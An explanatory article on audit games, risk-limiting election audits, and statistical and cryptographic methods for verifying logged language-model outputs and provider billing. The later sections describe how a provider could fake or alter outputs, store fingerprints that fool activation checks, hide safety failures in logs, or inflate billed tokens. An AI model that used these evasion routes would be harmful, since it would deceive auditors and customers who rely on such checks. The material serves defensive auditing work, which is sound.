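Hospitals usually let staff open patients' files freely, because a delay could harm a patient, and then review the access log for misuse. Blocki and colleagues model this review as a game in which the hospital can audit one of n accesses and the employee commits one violation. It is an ordinary security game except that the hospital also chooses a punishment x between 0 and 1, which the employee suffers only if an audit finds the violation.

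Punishment has a cost for the hospital as well. High fines can make staff fearful and less productive, so the model subtracts ax from the hospital's payoff, whether or not it catches anyone. If p is the probability of auditing the access that the employee misuses, the employee expects

p(U_a − x) + (1 − p)U_u,

where U_a and U_u are the employee's payoffs with and without an audit, before any punishment. In the three-record example, adding a penalty of 5 would cut the attacker's best expected gain from 3.75 to about 1.7. The hospital has to decide whether such a reduction is worth the harm to its staff.

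Choosing x makes the calculation harder because the employee's payoff contains the product of p and x. For a fixed punishment, the hospital can still use linear programs. But several punishment levels may each be better than the levels near them, so a simple search can stop at the wrong one. Trying many evenly spaced values can also take too long, because even tiny differences in x matter when a is high.

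Blocki and colleagues avoid both problems by showing what the best plan looks like. Except in simple special cases, the hospital either never audits an access or audits it just often enough that misusing it is as attractive to the employee as misusing the access the plan expects them to target. Sorting the accesses by the employee's gain leaves only a small number of cases to examine, each with one unknown. The method can get as close to the best plan as the hospital likes in polynomial time. The exact answer cannot always be written down, because the best punishment may be an irrational number.

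Hospitals have more than one auditor, and auditors specialise. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several auditors who can each review only certain accesses, such as those that raise financial or privacy concerns. Reformulating the problem made the calculations up to three times faster for audit games and more than 100 times faster for the related security games.

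### How much checking deters tampering

The earlier condition on the size of the penalty can also be stated as a minimum probability of checking. Let g be the attacker's gain if nobody checks the record, L the penalty if a check finds the tampering, and q the probability of a check. The attacker expects (1 − q)g − qL, which is negative when

q > g / (g + L).

If the penalty is four times the gain, checking the record more than 20% of the time is enough.

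The formula assumes that an attacker who is caught loses the gain. *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games* (Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone, 2024) also considers offenders who keep it. A police officer can stop someone from jumping a queue, but a driver without a parking permit has already parked when the officer arrives. The driver expects g − qL, so the audit probability q has to exceed g/L to deter him. If the penalty is four times the gain, q has to exceed 25%. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, even checking every car deters nobody. The same condition would apply to a company that falsifies a model's safety scores and keeps its revenue from early sales after an audit exposes the fraud.

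The condition also shows how many checks it takes to protect a whole set of records. For the records worth 10, 6 and 2, the auditor needs

10/(10 + L) + 6/(6 + L) + 2/(2 + L)

checks on average, plus a small margin. With a penalty of 5, this is about 1.5 checks, so one is not enough. With a penalty of 11, it is about 0.98, and a single random check can deter the attacker from altering any of the three.

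When the budget is too small to deter fraud everywhere, choosing where to deter it is NP-hard. Suppose an inspector can visit one of three sites each day. Fraud costs 7 per day at site A and 5 at each of sites B and C. Deterring fraud completely takes visits on 60% of days at A and on 50% of days at B or C. Less frequent visits prevent fraud only on the days they happen. Site A offers the most protection per visit, so the inspector might start there and spend the remaining 40% of days at B. This prevents an average loss of 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 9 per day. Splitting the time equally between B and C deters fraud at both and prevents a loss of 10.

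With many sites, finding a combination that uses the budget exactly can be as hard as the Partition problem. Jalota and colleagues give a greedy method that always achieves at least half of the best possible result. They also prove that with one extra inspector, the method does at least as well as the best plan without one, so hiring another inspector can be more useful than searching for a perfect plan. In simulations based on parking at Stanford University, their methods raised annual permit sales by more than $300,000, or about 2%, compared with the existing enforcement policy.

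A penalty that deters one alteration may not deter many. Suppose the auditor checks each record independently with a probability of 10%, and the penalty is ten times the gain from one alteration. Altering a single record is unprofitable, because any probability above 1/11, or about 9%, is enough to deter it. But suppose the attacker alters ten records, pays the penalty only once and keeps the gains from any that the auditor misses. On average, the attacker keeps nine gains and pays a penalty worth about 6.5, for a profit of about 2.5 gains. Under these assumptions, tampering is profitable if the attacker alters at least four records. The auditor can remove this incentive by checking all of the attacker's other records after finding one that was altered.

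### Which alerts to investigate

*To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) points out that audit games with a fixed list of targets don't fit hospital databases very well. A hospital's software raises alerts throughout the day, almost all of them about legitimate accesses, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center open patients' records about 1.8 million times on a workday, which sets off more than 30,000 alerts. The privacy officers can investigate only a small fraction of these alerts.

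Yan and colleagues therefore plan audits by type of alert. The auditor sets a limit on how much of the budget each type can use and draws an order of types at random. The auditor then works through the types in that order, moving on when a type reaches its limit or runs out of alerts, and stops when the budget is gone. Employees know the limits and the probability of each order, and they choose whose record to open, if anyone's. If there are 20 alerts of one type and the auditor investigates five, an employee who set off one of the 20 has a 25% chance of being caught.

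Finding the best plan is NP-hard even if only one order is allowed, because setting the limits is as hard as the knapsack problem. Yan and colleagues combine two approximate methods. The first takes the limits as given, starts with a single order and keeps adding orders that improve the plan. The second starts with generous limits and reduces them for as long as the plan improves. In a small artificial example with four types of alert, the combination came within about 1% of the best plan on average and tested only about 2.5% of the possible limits.

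The researchers then used Vanderbilt's logs for 28 workdays in 2017, which contained 48.6 million accesses. They looked for employees who shared a surname, address or department with the patient, or who lived within half a mile of them. Combinations of these signs gave seven types of alert, which together averaged about 420 a day. A sample of 50 employees and 50 patients provided 2,500 possible violations.

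With a budget of at least 90 investigations, about a fifth of the daily alerts, the plan deterred every simulated employee. It did better than choosing the order or the limits at random. Starting with the alerts worth the most to an attacker tended to perform very poorly, because employees could predict the order and choose a violation that the auditor would not reach. Given a large enough budget, the method also deterred every simulated attacker in a test on credit card applications.

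Yan and colleagues chose the gains and penalties themselves, and they assumed that every sampled employee was a potential violator who knew the audit plan and responded rationally. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much the results depend on the chosen values. The results therefore don't show that real employees would behave this way. The comparison between plans is more informative than the budget of 90, because all the plans were tested on the same simulated employees.

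### Looking for clues first

Auditors often make cheap enquiries before a full audit, such as interviewing staff or skimming accounts. *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, 2026) adds this step to the audit game. The auditor commits to a plan for both stages, the attacker chooses a target, and the auditor then investigates some targets and decides which to audit in full. An investigation can produce a clue even if nothing is wrong, and it can miss a real attack.

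Clues can save many audits. Suppose an investigation finds a clue at 80% of attacked targets and 10% of untouched ones. If the auditor investigates all of 100 targets and audits only those with clues, the auditor has an 80% chance of catching the attacker and does about 11 full audits on average. Without clues, giving every target the same 80% chance of being audited would take 80 audits. In experiments, Liu and Shen found that even a small budget for investigations helped the defender considerably.

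A full plan has to give audit probabilities for every combination of clues. With 30 targets there are about a billion combinations, and Liu and Shen call the problem intractable. They show that the auditor can ignore most combinations without losing anything, but the remaining problem still multiplies investigation probabilities by audit probabilities, which rules out standard fast methods.

They therefore study a simpler kind of plan, in which the decision to audit a target depends only on whether that target produced a clue. Under such plans, it is always best to audit a target that produces a clue. The method starts with a guess at how much the attacker can expect to gain, finds the plan that needs the least auditing to hold the attacker to that amount, and raises or lowers the guess until the auditing needed matches the budget. Each step is quick to compute. The simpler plan may be worse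 than the best full plan because it doesn't use a clue at one target as evidence about the others.

The reliability of clues is also fixed in the model, but an attacker who can influence the clues, for example by coaching the staff the auditor interviews, could make investigations much less useful.

### When many people can cheat

Das and colleagues model benefit audits in which thousands of people can cheat at once, which a security game with one attacker doesn't capture. They assume the pattern of behaviour that is worst for the auditor when several are consistent with everyone acting in their own interest.

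In one of its examples, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and the other half to 2. An applicant who falsely claims the larger payment gains 1 but faces a penalty of 4 if the auditor checks the claim, so lying pays if the auditor checks fewer than a quarter of the larger claims. At exactly a quarter, applicants are indifferent, and in the worst case everyone who can lie does. The auditor's payoff per applicant is then 0.25, but it jumps to almost 1.875 if the audit probability is even slightly higher. Since each extra audit costs money, any probability above a quarter is worse than a slightly lower one that is still above a quarter, which is why some of these audits have no optimal plan.

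With a fixed budget, each liar also makes the others less likely to be caught. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and the auditor can check 200 claims. If everyone is honest, only 500 claim the larger payment, and the auditor can check 40% of them, so lying isn't worth the risk. But if all 1,000 claim it, the auditor can check only 20%, and lying is worth the risk for everyone who is not entitled to it. Either situation can therefore persist. Das and colleagues show that everyone claiming the larger payment remains possible unless the budget exceeds 250 audits, however the auditor spends it. A company that audits thousands of data labellers could face the same problem, because a budget that is adequate while most of them are honest may fail once many start to cheat.

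### An honest log of dishonest acts

In all of these models, the auditor knows which items there are to check. When a nurse opens a neighbour's file, the hospital's log correctly shows who opened it and when, so the auditor only has to find out whether the nurse had a good reason. Yan and colleagues explicitly assume that logs are tamper-proof. They argue that manipulating the pattern of alerts would be far more trouble for an attacker than a few undetected violations are worth. This is plausible for a nurse, but less so for an administrator who can edit the log.

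If someone deletes an entry, its coverage probability is zero under every audit plan. If someone edits an entry so that it no longer raises an alert, the auditor will never consider it. An attacker can also add false alerts. If the auditor investigates five of 20 alerts at random, each has a 25% chance of being checked, but adding 80 false ones reduces that chance to 5%.

The deterrence condition still applies when the violation is altering a record, as long as the auditor has a complete list of records and can re-verify any of them without relying on the log's contents. Sealing the log can preserve the list from then on, but the auditor still needs another source for the true values, such as the paper ballots in an election.

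## Election audits that cap the chance of confirming a wrong result

The audit plans for airports and hospitals depend on estimates of what each target is worth to an attacker. Risk-limiting audits of elections need no such estimates. Officials draw paper ballots at random and check them until there is strong enough evidence that the reported winner really won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. Sixteen US states already used such audits when Texas began its first statewide one in November 2026, according to Radcliffe's *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026).

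The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit ends without a full hand count when such a count would show a different winner. Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Indian Elections*, explain that this worst-case figure holds whether the result is wrong because of a software bug, a careless official or an attacker who knows exactly how the audit will work. The limit has to be set before the audit starts, ideally by law, so that nobody can adjust the scrutiny to suit a particular contest.

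With a 5% risk limit, a wrong result has at least a 95% chance of going to a full count. The 5% is not the share of confirmed results that are wrong, which would be zero if every reported winner really won. The guarantee covers only who won, so the published totals may still be off.

### Comparing ballots with records

The most economical version works when the voting system stores a record of how it read each ballot and officials can match each record to its paper ballot. Mohanty and colleagues describe a form of it that most Colorado counties used for their legally required audits:

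1. The auditors check that the stored records produce the reported winner and that there are no more records than ballots.
2. They draw a record at random, fetch the matching ballot and read it by eye.
3. If the two differ, they work out how correcting the record would change the winner's lead. If the machine recorded a loser's vote as the winner's, the correction cuts the lead by two votes. If it recorded a blank ballot as a vote for the winner, the correction cuts the lead by one.
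4. They confirm the result if the condition below holds, and otherwise draw another record.

With the recommended settings, the condition for stopping after n ballots is

n ≥ (2.078 / μ) × (ln(1/α) + 0.656 o₁ + 3.281 o₂).

Here α is the risk limit, μ is the winner's lead over the closest rival as a share of all ballots, and o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of one-vote and two-vote errors found so far. The formula above leaves out errors that hurt the winner, which lower the requirement slightly.

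The rule amounts to a gambler starting with $1 and betting that each record will match its ballot. With a 10% margin, every match increases the gambler's money by about 5%, and a two-vote error takes away about 96% of it. If the reported winner didn't really win, at least 5% of the records must be false, because each false record can change the lead by at most two votes. On average, the gambler breaks even if exactly 5% are false and loses money if more are.

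*Efficient Weighting Schemes for Auditing Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2024) gives the mathematical result behind the risk limit. A gambler who starts with $1, can't go into debt and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditors confirm the reported winner when an imaginary gambler reaches $20. If that winner is wrong, the gambler's games are all fair or unfavourable, so the auditors have at most a 5% chance of confirming the result.

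The word "ever" means that auditors can check the evidence after each ballot and stop once it is sufficient. Ordinary significance tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, and Mohanty and colleagues warn that enlarging the sample and recalculating makes the tests' error rate far higher than the stated one. Auditors can also stop sampling and count every ballot. *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections* (2021) points out that anything that makes a full count more likely can't increase the risk.

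### How the margin determines the sample

The table gives sample sizes for a 5% risk limit. The last column is for ballot polling, in which auditors read random ballots without comparing them to individual records. It uses the estimate 2 ln(1/α)/m² from *ClipAudit* (2017), where α is the risk limit and m is the margin.

| Margin | Share of records that must be false if the winner is wrong | Ballots to compare if all match | Ballots to compare with one two-vote error | Ballots to read in a polling audit |
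|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 63 | 131 | About 600 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 623 | 1,305 | About 59,900 |

The figures for matching ballots are close to the Rule of Three, which would give 60 and 600. They are slightly higher so that the audit can continue after a two-vote error. With the setting that makes these figures smallest, a single such error would force a full count.

When the margin is one-tenth as large, a comparison audit must check ten times as many ballots, and a polling audit must check a hundred times as many. Polling needs more because the sample contains many votes for the loser even when the reported result is correct. In a 55–45 race, each ballot for the winner multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1 and each ballot for the loser by 0.9, so the losses cancel most of the gains.

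None of these figures depends on the size of the electorate. A state with ten million ballots needs about the same sample as a county with 100,000, if the margins are equal.

### Audits in Georgia and Texas

After the November 2026 elections, Georgia audited 20 contests with a 5% risk limit. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that officials hand-counted 600 random batches containing 1,050,204 ballots. Because many of these ballots counted towards several contests, officials made about 1.54 million checks. The hand counts agreed with the reported results in 99.98% of them, and officials said the remaining differences were within the normal error of a hand count.

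The sample was so large partly because Georgia checks whole batches, in this case about 1,750 ballots each. Officials counted more than 231,000 ballot cards in the state's 2022 audit. Stark (2023) proposes a method called ONEAudit and calculates that it would have needed about 1,300.

Matching individual ballots to records isn't always practical. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026) explain in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* that when voters feed their own ballots into a machine, the machine shuffles the ballots to protect privacy. Finding a particular ballot can then mean searching a whole batch.

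A very close race can require an audit to count every ballot. In the 2020 presidential election, Georgia's machine count put the candidates 0.3% apart. VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) describes the resulting hand count of just over five million ballots in 41,881 batches.

Texas had an easier case in 2026, when the reported winner of its Senate race led by 12 percentage points, or about 1.19 million votes. At that margin, the formulas give 52 ballots for a comparison audit and about 416 for a polling audit. For the reported winner to have lost, about 600,000 ballots would have to be misrecorded, and 100 random comparisons would almost certainly find at least one of them. Radcliffe quotes the activist Joe Oltmann, who nonetheless objected that "a dice roll is not an audit" and called for a hand count of the whole race. Oltmann's other demand, that the state publish every record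 of who had held the ballots, is better justified, because no sample can make up for paper that someone has tampered with.

### What the guarantee rests on

Every risk-limiting audit assumes that a full count of the paper would show who won. If someone has replaced the ballots, the auditors will compare false records with false paper and find a match. Mohanty and colleagues call an audit of an unreliable paper trail "security theater" and say officials must first check that the trail is complete and intact.

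The auditors also need a complete list of the ballots. Suppose the reported result is 50,500 votes to 49,500, and a forgotten box holds another 1,001 ballots for the reported loser. If the list omits the box, the auditors will never draw from it, and every ballot they do draw may match its record even though the reported winner lost. Fuller and colleagues note that errors in the list about as large as the margin can invalidate an audit.

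Making an accurate list can take far more work than the audit itself. Researchers estimate that making the list accounts for 95% to 99% of the total time in large states with moderate margins. They propose a faster method. Officials weigh or measure the stacks of ballots, check that the machine's figures are roughly right, and then hand-count a random selection of batches. For a comparison audit in California with a 3% margin, they estimate that this would cut the total time by a factor of about 438.

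When auditors can't find a listed ballot, they assume the worst. *SOBA* (2011) has them count it as a vote for the runner-up, so losing ballots makes a result harder to confirm. An auditor of an AI log could similarly count an output as a safety violation if the input needed to re-run it is missing.

Whether auditors sample from the records or from the paper ballots also matters. Fuller and colleagues consider an attacker who gives several ballots the same identifying number. These ballots all match one true record, which leaves room for false records whose numbers appear on no ballot. An auditor who samples from the records will eventually draw a false one and find no matching ballot. Sampling from the paper will never reach the false records, so that method needs an extra test for repeated numbers.

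As in any sampling audit, the records must be final before the draw. In *Doing More With Less*, Ek, Blom and colleagues (2025) assume that officials commit to every record before the audit begins. The draw must also be unpredictable. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) describes randomly picked state employees rolling 20 ten-sided dice, and Texas officials rolled 20 dice in public.

### Where strategy still helps

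A risk-limiting auditor doesn't need to know which records are false and avoids the hard choice in the recount game. But the auditor can't limit the amount of work in advance, because only a full count can correct a wrong result.

An auditor can still decide strategically where to sample. Mohanty and colleagues show this with India's parliament, where a party needs 272 of 543 seats for a majority. If a party reportedly won 300 seats, it lacks a majority only if at least 29 of those results are wrong. Auditors can therefore combine evidence across seats and need less from each one. With a 10% margin in every seat and no errors, their combining formula requires about 28 ballots per seat, compared with 63 to confirm each seat separately.

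*Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) combines the evidence by multiplying the gamblers' winnings from different seats. Three matching ballots per seat would then be enough in this example. If 29 results were wrong, the auditors would draw 87 ballots from those seats. Each ballot would have at least a 5% chance of exposing a false record, so the chance that all 87 match would be at most about 1%.

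If the first samples aren't enough, the auditors can choose which seats to sample further. Mohanty and colleagues suggest favouring seats with large margins, where each extra ballot adds more evidence. A poor choice adds work but doesn't weaken the guarantee, as long as the auditors still draw ballots within each seat at random.

### Verdicts that depend on more than a vote total

Ek and colleagues describe an audit that works for almost any rule that turns records into a verdict. The auditor first finds the smallest number of records that would have to be false for the verdict to be wrong, then uses a random sample to test whether the number of false records is below that minimum.

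Finding the fewest ballots that must be changed to elect a different candidate means solving the attacker's problem against a defender who never checks anything. This number can be surprisingly small. In one example, 60 voters rank the candidates, and the last-placed candidate drops out after each round. The winner leads by four votes in the final round, but changing one ballot changes who drops out first and elects somebody else. Under this voting rule, computing the number is NP-hard, although it is usually feasible in practice.

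The auditor doesn't need the exact number, because any proven lower bound gives a valid audit. For a four-seat contest in Glasgow with 8,869 ballots, Ek and colleagues showed that at least 161 records would have to be false for the reported result to be wrong. In simulations with no mismatches, the audit needed 168 ballots on average.

Because the method is this simple, it counts every mismatch against the verdict, even one that hurt the winner. In simulations with 100,000 records where 1% would have to be false to change the result, auditors checked an average of 312 records when none were wrong and 1,143 when 0.3% were wrong. When 1% were wrong, they had to check almost everything. Harmless differences between a logged output and its re-run would also increase the number of checks, and an attacker could plant errors just to make the audit exceed its budget.

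Some AI rankings would take many re-checks to confirm, even if every record were correct. On Chatbot Arena, where Huang and colleagues found that two votes decided first place, an audit with a 5% risk limit would have to re-verify more than three quarters of the votes, and it may not be possible to re-verify a preference.

### When the budget runs out

Checking a pass/fail verdict on an AI model can take far fewer re-runs. Suppose the developer with a million logged outputs may release the model if at most 10,000 of them break a safety rule, and 5,000 are logged as violations. The verdict is wrong only if more than 5,000 other outputs, just over 0.5% of the log, break the rule but are not logged as violations. About 600 re-runs that all match the log are enough for a 5% risk limit, well within the budget of 10,000.

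If the log instead shows 9,800 violations, just over 200 hidden ones would reverse the verdict. Confirming the verdict takes about 15,000 matching re-runs, which is more than the developer's budget allows.

If the verdict were wrong, all 10,000 re-runs would match at most about 13% of the time. A full match is therefore evidence in the model's favour, but it doesn't meet the 5% standard, and the developer can't relax that standard afterwards and call the verdict confirmed. With a sequential test, the developer can keep these results and add more re-runs if more computing time becomes available.

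Some election audits also cap the number of ballots sampled. In the polling method that Mohanty and colleagues describe, auditors who pass the cap count every ballot by hand. If they approved the result at that point instead, the audit would no longer limit the chance of confirming a wrong result. In an election with a 1% margin, an auditor who checks 100 ballots against their records and approves the result if they all match could confirm a wrong winner about 61% of the time.

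Re-running the whole log would take 100 times the budget, so the developer cannot fall back on a full count. The developer can still keep the 5% limit on wrong approvals by withholding approval whenever the budget runs out. This rule will leave some safe models unapproved, especially those whose reported number of violations is close to the maximum allowed.

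## Re-running logged language-model outputs

The calculations for the developer's log assume that a re-run shows clearly whether a logged output is genuine. In practice, a language model can give different outputs when an honest developer runs it twice on the same input, so the auditor needs a test that separates harmless differences from tampering.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software typically drops the least likely tokens, adds random noise to the remaining logits and picks the token with the highest total. The temperature setting controls the size of the noise, and a number called the seed determines the random values, so anyone with the seed can recreate them.

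*EigenAI* (2026) describes an output as a function of the model, the type of hardware, the prompt, the seed and the settings for picking tokens. To reproduce an output exactly, an auditor needs all of these, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can change the result. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Running a language model takes an enormous number of additions, and their order can depend on the graphics chip (GPU), the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

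*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, without random noise, and produced 80 different outputs. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs differed from the original run. Such differences arise because tiny rounding errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the text may be completely different. An auditor who compared only whole texts would accuse many honest providers.

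One remedy is to make the calculation exactly repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at normal speed, then verifies them and rolls back any that fail. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that exact re-runs are possible without slowing the model down, even on a different type of NVIDIA GPU, if the auditor has the right information about the original run. Any mismatch is then suspicious. Without that information, the auditor needs a statistical test, which will sometimes flag a genuine output or miss a false one.

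### Comparing tokens and activations

Karvonen and colleagues developed two such tests. Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference") needs only the logged tokens, the prompt, the seed and the settings, plus a trusted copy of the model:

1. The auditor feeds the prompt and the logged output into the model together. This gives the logits at every position, given the logged text before it, so one differing token doesn't spoil the later comparisons.
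2. The auditor recreates the noise from the seed and finds the token that the re-run would pick at each position.
3. Each logged token receives a score, which is zero if the re-run picks the same token.
4. The auditor caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

If the re-run picks token r and the log contains token t, the score is

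(ℓᵣ + T·gᵣ) − (ℓₜ + T·gₜ),

where ℓ is a token's logit, g is its noise and T is the temperature. Suppose the totals at one position are 5.2 for "Paris", 5.1 for "Lyon" and 0.5 for "Rome". If the log contains "Lyon", the score is 0.1, which rounding could easily explain. If it contains "Rome", the score is 4.7, which rounding rarely explains. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match exactly.

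Activation-DiFR compares activations, the internal numbers a model computes before its logits. While generating the output, the provider compresses thousands of activations per token into a short fingerprint, using a random projection that the auditor can reproduce. The auditor later recomputes the fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. Activations differ slightly even when the tokens match, so a few tokens provide a lot of evidence. But the method works only if the provider stored the fingerprints during generation. It also doesn't check how the software picked the tokens, so a provider could write any text, run the real model over it and store matching fingerprints.

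The researchers tested both methods on changes that a provider might make to save money, such as storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. They report the AUC, the chance that a random batch of tokens from an altered run looks more suspicious than a random honest batch. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column uses a stricter version that counts only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. All figures are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested.

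| Change to the run | Method | Tokens | AUC | AUC with under 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 4-bit weights | Activation-DiFR | 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 |
| 8-bit storage of the model's working memory | Token-DiFR | 300 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 8-bit storage of the model's working memory | Activation-DiFR | 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Wrong seed | Token-DiFR | 100 | 0.9999 | 0.998 |
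| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | Token-DiFR | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

Token-DiFR missed the temperature change because the honest runs came from different types of GPU, and the differences between them hid the change. When the auditor and the provider used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

Even a false-alarm rate of 1% is high for an audit of a large log. If 100 of the developer's million outputs are false, 10,000 re-runs will include one of them on average and produce about 100 false alarms. The developer therefore needs a stricter threshold, or a second check of every flagged output on hardware that matches the original.

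A re-run also exposes an altered output more easily when the attacker has changed more of the text. The wrong-seed test resembles an attack that replaces a whole answer with another that the same model could have written, and 100 tokens were enough to detect the wrong seed. A single changed word is much harder to prove. In honest runs of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, only about one token in 100,000 had a score above 4.5, but the re-run would have dropped four or five in 10,000 as too unlikely to consider. About a fifth of honest 500-token outputs would contain at least one of these dropped tokens, so one seemingly impossible word doesn't prove that somebody edited the text.

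### Why checking costs less than generating

A model generating text must finish each token before starting the next. An auditor already has the whole text and can run the model on every position in parallel. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses this to check providers who run a model on their own machines. For every 32 tokens, the provider stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer. Similar activations produce similar fingerprints, so the comparison can tolerate rounding errors, whereas the cryptographic hashes used for sealing change completely if a single digit changes.

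TOPLOC can detect a changed model or prompt, but it uses the same threshold for every model, and Karvonen and colleagues report that this threshold misses smaller changes such as reduced precision. With a detector trained for each model, TOPLOC fingerprints also revealed 4-bit weights within a few tokens, but Activation-DiFR achieved the same accuracy with 25% to 75% less data.

Estimates of the saving from parallel checking vary widely. Karvonen and colleagues say that a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained with the help of untrusted computers, puts the speed-up from TOPLOC at up to 100 times. In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that checking takes about 1% of the resources that generating does.

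The developer's budget covers 10,000 full re-runs. If checking an output is four times as fast as a full re-run, the same budget covers 40,000 outputs, and the chance of finding at least one of 100 altered outputs rises from 63% to 98%. If checking is 100 times as fast, the developer can check the whole log.

### Auditing a model whose weights are secret

These methods require the model's weights, which companies with closed models don't share. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, propose an audit in which the company proves that it ran the right model without revealing it:

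1. The company publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the full-precision model.
2. With every answer, it seals the logits it used by sending the customer their fingerprint.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like those of an ordinary customer, and asks for a proof only after receiving the answer.
4. The company recalculates the logits with the full-precision model and proves how far they are from the ones it used.

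The auditor then counts how often the two sets of logits give clearly different probabilities for the next token. For Llama 3 70B, they differed clearly for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% when the server calculated with 8-bit numbers, and 11% when it used a much smaller model instead.

Checking a single request often misses a false answer. At a threshold that Guo and colleagues estimate gives fewer than one false alarm in 100,000 requests, the test caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of the 8-bit answers and between 42% and 99% of those from a smaller model. Even a low detection rate can be enough over many audits. If a company cheats on 10% of requests and the test catches 1% of the false answers, each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching one, and about 3,000 audits have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

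To protect honest companies, Guo and colleagues would allow up to three alarms per 3,000 daily audits. This lowers the daily chance of exposing the cheating company, but that chance is still at least 30%, so the company would have only about a 1 in 44,000 chance of going 30 days without being exposed.

Recording the logits slows the service by at most 1%, but producing the proofs is slow. The prototype recalculates the logits in a secure enclave, a protected part of an ordinary processor, instead of using purely cryptographic proofs. This takes 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer on a GPU, so three thousand proofs take at least as long as generating 1.2 million answers. That is little extra work for a service that handles billions of requests a day, but the developer could re-run the entire million-output log in less time.

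Purely cryptographic proofs are slower still. In one *Seal, Then Sample* test, one run of a large model took 13.9 hours, nearly all spent repeating the model's calculation in whole numbers. The method seals the calculation in 163 chunks and proves five of them. An auditor can check the proof in 46 seconds without the weights, but if the five are chosen uniformly, a single false chunk has only a 3% chance of being among them.

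IMMACULATE also assumes that a company cheats to save or make money. Guo and colleagues argue that such a company gains nothing by inventing logits, because producing convincing ones would require running a better model. This argument doesn't apply to someone hiding a safety failure, who may be willing to use extra computing time to make a convincing fake.

If the company won't cooperate at all, the auditor can only send test requests and study the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calculates how many requests the auditor needs to detect a company diverting only a small share of them to another model. If that share halves, the number needed doubles when the two models' answers are easy to tell apart, and quadruples when they are not. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also use different settings, often without documenting them, so comparing a service with a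 single reference copy can produce false accusations. It therefore requires that a test flag each honest service in its evaluation at most 10% of the time.

### Auditing the bill

Customers usually pay per token, but the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A provider could charge for "Morocco" as three tokens when the model produced it as one. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test for this that uses the same kind of imaginary gambler as a risk-limiting election audit.

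The auditor uses the model's probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would use, on average, to write each text. The gambler bets that the bills are too high. After each output, the auditor multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λE,

where E is the number of tokens billed minus the estimate, and λ sets the size of the bet. The auditor accuses the provider if the gambler turns $1 into $20, which limits the chance of a false accusation to 5%. With λ = 0.07, a steady excess of one token per output would take the gambler past $20 after 45 outputs, and an excess of three would do so after 16. Real estimates vary from one output to the next, so detection can take longer. In simulations, the audit caught every type of overcharging within about 70 outputs and never flagged an honest provider.

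The test shows that a provider is overcharging, but not which bills are wrong. It requires access to the model's probabilities, and Velasco and colleagues did not try it on real providers. An auditor can also run it on bills that customers saved before the provider knew about the audit.

Re-running logged outputs would not detect a provider that makes the model write more than it needs to, for example with a hidden instruction to give long explanations, because the customer does receive every token on the bill. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this, all of which made outputs more than ten times as long on average. They also found that once a model is giving inflated answers, asking for even longer ones has much less effect.

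The audit sends 20 questions twice, once as they are and once with a request for a longer answer. A question scores two points if the second answer is no longer than the first, and one point if it is longer by up to about 60%. The audit flags the service if the three highest scores add up to at least three. It needs only 40 requests and no access to the model. The headline detection rate of 85.1% is an average over providers that inflate anywhere from none to all of their answers, so it isn't the share of dishonest providers that the audit catches. The false alarm rate averaged less than 2%, but reached 7.3% for one model with the harmless instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

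The audit flagged 7 of 15 real services, but Chen and colleagues stress that this doesn't prove misconduct. All seven advertised GPT-5.4 or a later model, and the audit flagged none of the four that advertised the older GPT-4o mini. The researchers had set their thresholds using other models, and the newer ones may respond less to requests for longer answers, which could explain the flags without misconduct.

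### Choosing which outputs to check

| Method | How the auditor chooses | Use on an existing log |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | Random outputs, or the auditor's own requests | Yes, with the prompt, seed and settings |
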